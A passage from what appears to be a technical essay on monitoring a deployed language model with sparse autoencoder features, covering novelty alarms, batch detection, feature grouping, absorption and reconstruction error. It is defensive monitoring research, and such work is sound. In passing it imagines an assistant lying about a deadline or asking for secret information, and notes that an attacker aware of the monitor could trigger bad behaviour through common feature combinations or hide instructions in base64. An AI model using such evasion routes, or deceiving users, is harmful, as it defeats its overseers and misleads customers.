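|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3,679 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 5,720 | 2,325 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 942 | 861 |

Using ten times more reference data eliminates the alarms from features that fire at a rate of one in 100 million, but barely reduces those from the rarest features. It also increases the risk that the data contain the bad behaviour. Merging features into groups also reduces alarms, because a rare feature no longer looks new once another member of its group has fired.

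Keeping a separate baseline for each kind of use makes averages and firing rates more meaningful but tends to increase novelty alarms. Suppose 10,000 features each fire on one in 10 million tokens in every kind of use. A pooled record of 100 million tokens would probably contain all of them, while ten separate records of 10 million tokens would each miss about 3,680. The extra alarms may be worthwhile if the operator wants to know when a poetry feature fires on a tax question. Otherwise, a sensible compromise is to judge novelty against the pooled record and use the separate records for the other scores.

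Ranking alarms by severity helps a reviewer who has time for only 100 out of 1,000, although it doesn't reduce the number of alarms. The ranking has to be better than random, since a random one would put a real alarm in the top 100 only 10% of the time. An operator could rank alarms by the number of new features or by how strongly those features fire. Ranking by the features' labels, with "deceiving someone" above "Faroese text", is probably more effective, but it requires someone to guess what misbehaviour will look like, and monitoring features was supposed to avoid that.

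A second detector could check the alarms instead. If it also caught 90% of real cases and flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent of the monitor's, about one in 13 of the alarms it confirmed would be real. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a strange but harmless text may well trigger both.

### Judging batches instead of single inputs

A change too slight to notice in one answer may be obvious in thousands. Suppose a feature normally fires in 1% of answers. In a batch of 10,000 answers, the operator expects it to fire in about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. If it fires in 150, chance is a poor explanation, because even among 131,072 features with this rate, the operator would expect fewer than one to rise that far by chance.

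In its first update on the Alice and Bob models, EleutherAI compared detectors that score one input at a time with batch detectors, which can use the whole test set. The batch detectors received the reference and test questions as separate sets, with no labels showing which test questions were Bob's. All of the detectors used raw activations or attribution on Mistral 7B, without SAE features.

The best batch method, quantum entropy, rescales activations so that the reference data vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight to the directions in which the test batch varies most. If the batch mixes Alice and Bob questions, the difference between them may be one of those directions. The table compares the AUROC of quantum entropy with that of the Mahalanobis distance, the best single-input method on average.

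| Task | Single inputs | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| Population and four arithmetic tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.814 |
| Science questions | 0.595 | 0.637 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.871 | 0.936 |

The improvement on Sentiment is impressive because most single-input methods did poorly there. Results also improved without batches on natural language inference, where a single-input method based on attribution reached 0.939.

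These tests suit batch methods because Bob repeatedly uses one odd strategy. EleutherAI points out that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. Rarity is an even bigger obstacle. When a share $f$ of a batch is shifted by a distance $\delta$ in one direction, the variance in that direction increases by $f(1-f)\delta^2$. This increase is $0.25\,\delta^2$ if half the questions are Bob's, but 25,000 times smaller if one input in 100,000 is anomalous. A batch method also can't stop a harmful answer before the user receives it, unless the operator holds back the whole batch.

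### Comparing sets of answers

Researchers can also use SAE features to compare two sets of model responses. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave responses from different models to the same "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of its SAE's 65,536 features fired in each response. They subtracted each feature's frequency in one set from its frequency in the other and kept the features with the largest differences, up to 200. A language model relabelled these features and summarised them as at most ten hypotheses about how the sets differed. Another model call checked each hypothesis against the responses.

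For comparison, the researchers had a language model read corresponding responses directly and list the differences. Either the model then summarised these differences or the researchers grouped them by similarity. In comparisons among ten recent models, the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens, against 25.3 million for summarising and 27.5 million for grouping. Much of the reduction came from reusing recorded features across comparisons. The SAE method's hypotheses also identified larger differences on average. For example, xAI's Grok-4 asked for more context or details 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, which did so next most often.

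The SAE had little or no advantage in simpler comparisons. With only two sets of responses, its hypotheses covered about as many distinctive responses as those from the direct methods, or slightly fewer. On film descriptions with known genres, the SAE's top five features scored 0.75 for similarity to the right answer, while asking GPT-5 for the main difference scored 0.90. On responses rewritten in a known tone, the SAE scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.78.

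Still, some findings would have been hard to predict. LLaVA-Next, which was fine-tuned from Vicuna-7B to handle images, inserted phrases with "everybody" or "nobody" into its answers for no apparent reason. It did this 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna-7B on the same prompts.

The features come from the reader model, so this method compares what the models wrote, not how they produced it. It would miss a model that produced its usual answers through an unusual internal process. The dictionary may also lack the features a safety monitor most needs. Only 61,521 of the features had labels, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire, the company that supplied the SAE, had removed many harmful features.

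The method also cannot detect rare behaviour. It kept only features whose frequencies differed by more than three percentage points, and most comparisons used 1,000 prompts. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 answers, a set of 1,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing no example.

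## Should features be watched singly or in groups?

A dictionary may contain dozens of features for closely related things. A monitor can count how often each one fires, or it can merge related features into a group (coarse-graining) and count how often any of them fires. An operator can group features that have similar directions, have similar labels, or fire together. Groups can also come from training a smaller dictionary, or from training one dictionary at several levels of detail.

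Watching features in groups is better for detecting a slight change across many of them, while watching them singly is better for detecting a large change in one. The operator usually doesn't know which kind of change to expect, so it makes sense to watch at several levels of grouping. The statistical penalty for doing so is small, but deciding which features belong together is harder.

### How one feature becomes several

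Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small language model. Among other things, they compared how the dictionaries represented base64, a way of writing any computer file as a string of ordinary characters. The dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on all such strings. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, three features covered roughly the same strings. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings on which it fired most strongly and found readable text. The dictionary of 16,384 features had many more base64 features. This division of one feature into several as the dictionary grows is known as feature splitting.

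Feature splitting affects which features count as new. Suppose a company's reference data contain base64 strings that encode pictures, but none that encode text. The first string that encodes text activates a familiar feature in the smallest dictionary, but in the middle one it may activate a feature that never appeared in the reference data. An alarm in that case might be useful, because somebody could be using base64 to get written instructions past a filter.

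Other splits are much less interesting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Few operators would want an alarm the first time a token starts with a capital L.

Some fine distinctions between features affect what a model writes. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. A larger dictionary has a narrower feature for "the" in writing about machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Merging the narrow features would discard this difference.

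### The cost and the gain of grouping

Suppose an operator merges 1,000 features that each fire on average once per 100 million tokens. After 100 million reference tokens, about 37% of the features have not fired, but the group has fired about 1,000 times. The group therefore doesn't count as new, so its unseen members no longer cause harmless alarms. Even a group of ten such features has only a 0.005% chance of not firing in the reference data.

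Grouping features also removes useful alarms. Suppose one of the 1,000 features is connected with misbehaviour, and in the next 100 million tokens it fires 11 times instead of once. If firings are independent, the count for a rare feature follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 11 or more firings is about 1 in 100 million, which is strong evidence of a change. But the ten extra firings raise the group's total only from about 1,000 to about 1,010. The standard deviation of that total is about 32, so it would reach 1,010 by chance about 38% of the time.

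Grouping features helps when a change is spread across several of them. Suppose ten related features average one firing each, and each fires twice. A feature with that average has a 26% chance of firing at least twice, so none of the ten stands out. Together, though, they have fired 20 times when the average is ten, and the chance of at least 20 firings is only about 0.3%.

In a large dictionary, even a 0.3% probability is weak evidence. A dictionary of 131,072 features has about 13,100 groups of ten, and if they all behaved normally, about 45 of them would produce a result this extreme. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among all the groups at 5%, the threshold must be a total that a group would reach by chance less than four times in a million, which raises it from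 20 firings to 28.

The gain also depends on the features firing at different times. If the ten features always fire together, 20 firings amount to only two events where one is normal, and the probability of seeing that by chance is back to 26%. An operator can avoid counting the same event ten times by counting the texts in which at least one member fires. Groups are therefore most useful when their members respond to different cases of the same thing, such as different first names.

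### Watching several levels at once

An operator can watch single features, small groups and large groups together, and divide the acceptable chance of a false alarm among the three levels. The table shows how many firings are needed for an alarm over 100 million tokens. It assumes 131,072 features that each fire once on average in that period, and a 5% chance of any false alarm, split equally among the levels. The last column shows the number needed if the operator watched only that level.

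| What the operator counts | Number of tests | Average firings | Needed when watching all three levels | Needed when watching this level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 131,072 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Groups of 10 | 13,107 | 10 | 29 | 28 |
| Groups of 1,000 | 131 | 1,000 | about 1,120 | about 1,110 |

Watching all three levels barely raises the thresholds, because the probability of a high count falls quickly as the count rises. Some of the tests overlap, since a feature's firings also count towards its groups. The correction is still valid, but the overlap makes the thresholds slightly stricter than necessary.

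Each level detects a change that the others miss. If one feature fires ten times, it triggers an alarm, but its group of ten features reaches only about 19 firings, too few for a group alarm. If ten related features each fire three times, their group reaches 30 and triggers an alarm, though each feature is well short of ten. A 12% rise across 1,000 features triggers an alarm at the highest level, but adds only about one firing to a group of ten.

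Real dictionaries mix common and rare features, so an operator would have to calculate a threshold for each feature or group from its own firing rate. The operator would also need a separate method for choosing the groups, because there is no reason to expect features chosen at random to change together.

### Which features belong together?

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists what researchers compare when they match features between dictionaries: directions, the inputs on which features fire, effects on the model's output, and written explanations. These comparisons can give conflicting results, and the same problem arises when an operator groups features within one dictionary.

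The simplest option is to train a second, smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary can summarize a model's features, but the summary may leave some out. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2 Small. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding features like this to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its reconstruction error, so they carried information that it lacked. A smaller dictionary is therefore better as an addition to a large one than as a replacement.

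Clustering by direction keeps all the features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) links features of an SAE for Mistral 7B when their cosine similarity is at least 0.5, and treats every connected set as a cluster. Two quite dissimilar features can therefore share a cluster if a chain of other features links them. Among clusters of more than three features, the median ratio of features to the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the cluster's variation was 1.67. At that ratio, a cluster of ten features would need about six dimensions, so its features overlap but are far from being copies of one another.

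Some evidence suggests that firing patterns are a better guide than directions for grouping features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests whether five similarity measures can sort nine features, the top three each for colours, days and temperature, back into their three groups. The two measures that did this most clearly were the chance that a feature fires when another does and the Ising coupling, which estimates whether one feature's firing makes another's more or less likely once the remaining features are taken into account. Cosine similarity and the correlation between feature values failed. Nine features are very few, so this result may not hold for a whole dictionary.

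A strongly negative Ising coupling can also be informative, because features that divide a subject between them may almost never fire together. Adding up counts is most useful for these features, since their firings don't duplicate each other.

Features that fire together can also seem related when they aren't. Researchers often treat one feature as a special case of another if the second fires whenever the first does. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a general feature with three apparent special cases, one of which represents a different concept. The general feature fired on that concept too, but only weakly and spuriously. Counting a feature as firing only when its value exceeds some minimum would probably remove some of these false links.

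Grouping features by their labels produces groups that a reviewer can easily understand, but the labels may be inaccurate. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages that activate a feature and asked it to write similar ones. In preliminary experiments, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it. They suspect that such descriptions are sometimes too general and imprecise. Groups based on these descriptions could easily combine features that respond to different things.

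Many features belong to more than one group. Bricken and colleagues found that features in a smaller dictionary can both split and merge to form those in a larger one, so they don't form a simple tree. Leask and colleagues dealt with this by training a second SAE on the directions of the first one's features. This "meta-SAE" breaks down a feature for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with E. Extra firings of the Einstein feature could then count towards a group for each component.

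The first SAE had 49,152 features, and the meta-SAE described each one using an average of four out of 2,304 components, so each component covers about 85 features on average. In a test, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a feature's components and picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the components explained only 55% of the variation in the features' directions, so these groups omit a lot of detail.

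The Einstein feature also illustrates how watching single features in a large dictionary can reveal new combinations of familiar things. Leask and colleagues give a simpler example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape. A large one might have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square needs only one feature to fire instead of two. If the reference data contain blue circles and red squares but no blue squares, a blue square that appears later will raise the novelty count with the large dictionary but not with the small one. This works only if the SAE learned a feature for the combination during training.

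### When a specific feature replaces a general one

In a dictionary with both general and specific features, a general feature often doesn't fire along with its special cases. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, which has a feature for tokens that start with S. The feature fires on most of these tokens but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fires instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one's role.

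To confirm this, they had the model name the first letter of "short" and set the feature for "short" to zero. This had a much larger effect on the model's preference for the right letter than removing any other feature. They then repeated the experiment after removing the part of the feature's direction that points towards "starts with S", and the effect almost vanished, so the feature for "short" had been supplying the first-letter information.

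Absorption occurs because SAE training rewards sparsity. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two directions at right angles, and the activation contains one unit of each. An SAE could represent it with two features of value 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. It could also use a single feature that points halfway between the two directions, with a value and penalty of about 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, combining the directions loses no accuracy. In a TopK SAE, using one feature instead of two leaves room for another to fire.

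Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE learned a general feature that did not activate when the specific one appeared.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language model SAE it tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those where fewer features fire on each token. The paper says its figures are probably too low, because it counted only cases in which the general feature was completely silent and one other feature had clearly taken over. Its test also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the first letter to a later token. This makes it hard to judge how common absorption is in the later layers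 that a monitor might use.

Absorption can cause false alarms. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for Scandinavian languages, but features for Danish and Swedish have absorbed it. A bank's reference data contain thousands of chats in Danish and Swedish but none in Norwegian. The general feature has never fired on these data, so it could raise a novelty alarm on the first Norwegian chat. Without absorption, it would have fired on the Danish and Swedish chats, and the Norwegian chat wouldn't make it look new.

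Feature absorption can also cause the monitor to miss a change. Suppose the bank tracks how often a general feature for "asking for secret information" fires. After an update, the assistant asks slightly more often for PINs, passwords and card numbers, but each kind of request has its own feature that fires instead of the general one. The general feature's count doesn't change, and none of the specific features' counts rises enough to stand out. Counting all of these features as a group could reveal the increase.

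The novelty count is less vulnerable to missed alarms of this kind. If a feature for PIN requests is already familiar, the reference data must contain a PIN request. That is also a request for secret information, so the general feature would have been familiar even without absorption. Absorption can reduce the number of new features that fire on an input, but not to zero if the specific concept always implies the general one.

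Putting the general and specific features in one group would solve much of the problem, but the usual methods may fail to group them. The directions of the "short" and "starts with S" features had a cosine similarity of only 0.12, far below the 0.5 used to cluster the Mistral features. The two features also don't fire together on "short", so a search for features that fire together could miss the link. A search for features that fire together less often than chance would predict may work better.

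### Features in larger dictionaries are less reliable

Absorption is only one reason a feature may fail to activate when it should. Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens, whatever the reason. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it activates on a text similar to those that normally activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones with the same properties. They took the share of new passages that activated the feature as its sensitivity.

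This measure is meaningful only if the new passages really are similar. To check, people compared 102 passages with examples for a feature, without knowing where each passage came from. They judged that 79% of the generated passages that did not activate the feature were indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of those that did. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the feature rather than from dissimilar passages.

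Tian and colleagues then compared 29 published SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%. Sensitivity still fell with dictionary size after the researchers accounted for how often the features fired. The same decline appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven types, trained on two models. At a given size, features were more reliable in SAEs that let more of them fire on each token.

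A feature with a clear label can still be unreliable. In one dictionary of a million features, 1,347 of those researchers tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

A feature with low sensitivity can cause false alarms as well as missed events. Suppose a feature fires on only 20% of texts about its subject, and the reference data contain five such texts. If the misses are independent, there is a 33% chance that the feature fired on none of the five, so a sixth text could raise an alarm about a subject that the reference data already cover. If the feature fired on 90% of such texts, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000.

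Grouping might help with both problems. If two features respond to the same subject and each independently misses 14% of cases, they will both miss the same case only about 2% of the time. But if the same unusual phrasing causes both to fail, the group will be no more reliable than a single feature. Tian and colleagues suggest studying groups of features that together respond reliably to a concept, but they didn't test any.

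They also excluded the rare features that matter most for novelty alarms. To be included, a feature had to provide at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about one per 130,000. A feature that fires once per 100 million tokens is about 750 times rarer than that minimum. The researchers also excluded features that often failed to fire when they shortened the example passages. Together, these requirements removed 51% of the features from the dictionaries of 65,000 and 79% from those of a million. The average sensitivity of the excluded features could be higher or lower than that of the included ones.

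### One dictionary with several levels

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to keep general features intact while still learning specific ones. They named the method after Russian nesting dolls. Their largest dictionaries have 65,536 features, but the first 2,048 also have to work as a dictionary on their own, and so do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ features, training minimises mainly the sum of the errors at all five sizes:

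$$\sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that have their own specific features. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". When the dictionary grew to 1,000 features, the general feature stopped firing on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had features of their own. In a Matryoshka SAE, a general feature near the start of the list can't stop firing on "Lily" without hurting reconstruction, because the smallest dictionary must reconstruct that activation without the specific feature. A Matryoshka SAE trained on the same model kept the general feature intact and still learned separate features for the two names.

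The improvement was also large on Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 features firing per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. It needed an average of one feature per letter instead of three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in activations (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

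For monitoring, the main advantage is that the operator may need to form fewer groups. If a general feature fires along with its special cases, its count serves as the count for the group. The operator can watch the first 2,048 features for broad changes and the later ones for narrow changes, while running the model's activations through only one SAE. Bussmann and colleagues tested how well their features represent known concepts, but not whether the features give better alarms.

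Later work has found limits to this approach. Tian and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also fell as the SAEs grew. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that nesting dictionaries reduces absorption, but features that fire together tend to be abstract, with no clear order from general to specific. Researchers also have to work out the links between general and specific features after training for most of these SAEs, and the links cover at most about half of the features.

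Another design in the same study, H-SAE, builds the hierarchy into the dictionary, so that general and specific features consistently fire together. But their values are poorly correlated, so a specific feature can fire strongly while the general one fires very weakly. This has little effect on a monitor that only counts firings, but it could distort scores that use feature values, such as the Mahalanobis distance. The general feature could also go unrecorded if the operator ignores weak activations.

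Retraining the dictionary may also change the levels. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will appear in different training runs, or when the number of firing features changes. An operator who replaces the SAE therefore has to process the reference data again and check the groups, even if the language model hasn't changed.

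## What if no feature stands for the thing that changed?

The monitor can only count features that the dictionary contains, whether an operator watches them individually or in groups. One objection to the whole approach is that an SAE learns its features from data, so it apparently needs examples of an anomaly to learn a feature for it. An operator who already had such examples would hardly need an unsupervised monitor.

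The objection is strongest when the SAE's training data are also the reference data. Every working feature has then fired in the reference data, so only dead features can count as never seen. But most SAEs are trained on a large general collection of text, and the reference data are much narrower. General text describes plenty of fraud, sabotage and lying, even if the monitored model has never done any of these. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, though they caution that knowing about lies is different from telling them. A rare behaviour can therefore have a feature if the same feature also fires on text about that behaviour.

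Defenders of the method can also reply that the operator can train the SAE on the suspect data too, watch for unusual correlations between familiar features, or watch for activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.

### Training on the suspect data

A bank could train its SAE on all its chats, reviewed and unreviewed, and then record which features fire in the reviewed ones. A feature that fires only in unreviewed chats would deserve attention. Nobody has to label the bad chats or even know that there are any. This method can't catch the first bad chat as it happens, because the SAE has to be trained on such chats first.

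The behaviour also has to be common enough for the SAE to learn a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept has to be, using 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They generally gave Claude a prompt that ended with a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features with the highest values on the last token. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description referred specifically to the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data.

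Common concepts nearly always had a feature, but rare ones often didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that weren't dead.

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Alive features | Frequency that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | just under 1 in 1 million tokens |
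| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but it represents concepts only about 12 times rarer, because most of its features are dead.

These figures are a rough guide for monitoring, because nobody can search for a behaviour the way they can search for a word. The procedure also misses any feature that is outside the top five or whose description is too general, so the dictionaries may cover more than the figures suggest. Because the SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's own, it isn't clear whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' data or in Claude's is what matters. If a concept is rare in the model's training data, the model may represent it too weakly for any SAE to learn it.

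Still, Claude knows about many things for which the dictionaries have no feature. It could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, makes a similar argument in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The dictionary has features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. Olah calls the missing features the "dark matter" of neural networks, because researchers can see hints of them but can't observe them directly. He suggests that features below some level of rarity may be effectively impossible to find unless dictionary learning becomes far more efficient.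 His note is informal, and the hundredfold figure is a guess based on examples.

### Once in a billion tokens

If the relationship continues to hold, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive features, about 83 times as many as the largest dictionary has. Templeton and colleagues also reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so it would rise about 7,000-fold, even if the share of dead features stayed at 65%.

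The dictionary would also be enormous. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the encoder and decoder together need 8,192 numbers per feature. A billion alive features would take about 8 trillion numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as the model has.

With less data, the SAE may never be trained on an example of the behaviour. A sample of 500 million tokens has a 39% chance of including something that happens once in a billion tokens. Even if the SAE did learn a feature for it, the researchers would probably count that feature as dead, because they checked for dead features on only 10 million tokens. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of not firing in a sample that size. An operator who removes dead features to save memory could therefore remove some that a novelty alarm needs.

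Misbehaviour usually lasts longer than one token. If answers are 1,000 tokens long and one in a million contains 200 tokens of misbehaviour, the misbehaviour makes up one token in 5 million. That is within the range of the largest dictionary. But all 200 tokens come from a single answer, so a feature learned from them might represent the customer's name or an odd phrase just as easily as the misbehaviour.

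Training on suspect data is therefore more promising when a behaviour appears in one answer in a hundred than when it appears in one in a million. At the higher rate, an operator may also be able to detect the change by comparing batches of answers.

### Where an unmatched activation goes

When the model represents something the dictionary has no feature for, the encoder still processes the activation. As an example, we take an activation of length 2 that points in a new direction, and for simplicity we assume that each feature has the same direction in the encoder and decoder.

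The new direction may lie halfway between two familiar features at right angles to each other. Both features fire at 1.41, and the decoder reproduces the activation exactly. With no reconstruction error and no new feature, only a score based on combinations of features can detect anything unusual. This is more likely with a large dictionary, which has more features to combine. In a harmless example from Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary with no feature for New York City could represent it by combining "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

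Alternatively, the new direction may slightly resemble just one existing feature, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. That feature fires with a value of 0.6, and 91% of the activation's squared length remains in the reconstruction error. If the feature never fired in the reference data, the novelty count goes up, but the feature doesn't represent what changed. A reviewer might read its label, "medieval coins", and dismiss the alarm because the answer has nothing to do with coins.

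Finally, the change may not make any feature fire. The encoder usually suppresses weak matches, either through its offsets or because TopK keeps only the strongest features. Everything new then stays in the reconstruction error.

| What happens to the new part | Alarm that could detect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It splits among familiar features | Pair score, or another score based on combinations | The features may often fire together anyway |
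| It activates an unrelated feature | Novelty count if that feature is new; surprisal if it is rare; Mahalanobis distance if its value is unusual | The label misleads the reviewer |
| It activates nothing | Reconstruction error | Other errors may hide it |

A real activation can be a mixture of all three, so the reply about correlations is partly right. An SAE trained only on normal data can still reveal an anomaly that combines known features in a new way. In the tests with unfamiliar subjects, checking pairs of features worked better than checking single ones, but an operator can learn little from pairs of rare features without a huge amount of reference data. An attacker who knows about the monitor could also look for a prompt that produces the bad behaviour through a common combination of features.

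### What is in the reconstruction error?

Monitoring reconstruction error doesn't require a matching feature, but the error has to stand out from what the SAE already loses on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

A small but important change could easily go unnoticed in an SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose the SAE normally loses 30% of an activation's squared length, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across tokens. If a new component is at right angles to the rest, one tenth as long as the normal activation, and completely lost, it would raise the relative error only to 30.7%. The component would have to be about 41% as long as the normal activation to raise the error to 40%, which is two standard deviations above average.

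*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what these errors contain. It uses "dark matter" to mean the part of an activation that an SAE doesn't reconstruct. This overlaps with Olah's missing features but isn't the same, because the error may contain things that aren't features.

The researchers used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear formula on about 150,000 activations to predict the squared length of the error from the activation, then tested it on 97,000 others. For most SAEs, the formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. A similar formula that predicted the error vector itself, both its direction and its size, explained 15% to 72% of the variation.

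An operator could improve the alarm by checking whether the error is larger than the formula predicts for this activation, rather than just whether it is large. If the formula explained 90% of the variation in the example above, the remaining standard deviation would be about 1.6 percentage points instead of 5. A new component would then need to be only about 22% as long as the normal activation to reach two standard deviations. However, the new component also changes the activation that goes into the formula, so the predicted error might rise too and hide some of the difference.

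Engels and colleagues also found that larger SAEs mostly have high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. High errors from two SAEs on the same token are therefore weak evidence of an anomaly, because the token may be hard for both to reconstruct.

Some of the error may not come from missing features. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear formula couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of firing features stayed the same. If this part consisted of features that small dictionaries lacked, larger dictionaries should have reduced it. The researchers also trained new SAEs separately on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error from one Gemma SAE. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less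 interpretable. These differences are modest, and both new SAEs learned some features, so the two parts aren't cleanly separated.

Searching harder for the right combination of existing features reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. A high error can therefore mean either that a feature is missing or that the activation has a structure that a sum of a few features can't describe.

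Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position. Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. Length can have a much larger effect if the SAE was trained only on short passages. With one set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, trained on passages of 128 tokens, reconstruction error and the number of firing features both rose sharply on longer passages, most of all in the early layers. A bank with such an SAE might get an alarm whenever a customer wrote a long complaint. It should either train the SAE on texts as long as its chats or compare each token's error with the errors at the same position in the reference data.

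An anomaly can also produce no extra error, because a model may behave badly in a new situation while its activations remain ordinary. The SAE may reconstruct the bank assistant's lie about a deadline as well as it reconstructs an honest answer.

If an operator uses only the reconstruction error, the autoencoder may not need to be sparse. An ordinary autoencoder, which forces each activation through a layer with fewer numbers than the activation has, may be easier to train. It loses whatever doesn't fit into those numbers, while an SAE loses whatever a few features can't represent, so the better choice depends on the anomaly. An operator who already has an SAE can get its error with almost no extra computation, but the error alone isn't a reason to train one.

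### Dictionaries for a narrow domain

An operator who knows where trouble is likely can make a rare concept more common in the SAE's training data. For example, a post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes dictionaries trained with extra biology data to produce "higher fidelity biology features". If a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in a million tokens of a bank's chats, an SAE trained on the chats might need only about a million alive features to have an even chance of including it.

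The bank could continue training a general SAE on its chats, or train a small one on them from scratch. It could also keep the general SAE and train a small second one to predict its errors. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction of an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the second SAE tries to reproduce

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

The general SAE has already represented common things such as grammar, so the second one can use its features for whatever is left.

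Experiments with Gemma 2B on school and college textbooks suggest a trade-off between these methods. Continuing to train the general SAE, or training a small one from scratch, preserved slightly more of the model's ability to predict the textbooks than the SAE trained on errors did. But the SAE trained on errors learned features that were rarer in general web text and less like the general SAE's. Continued training hardly changed the general SAE's features, so it would be a poor way to find new ones.

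A second SAE lets the operator keep the existing record for the general dictionary. If the same bad behaviour repeatedly causes high errors in unreviewed chats, the second SAE may also learn a feature for it. The behaviour then no longer causes such high errors, but its feature counts as never seen if the reviewed chats don't activate it. This alarm is more informative than a high error because a reviewer can much more easily find what the flagged passages have in common by reading those that activate the feature.

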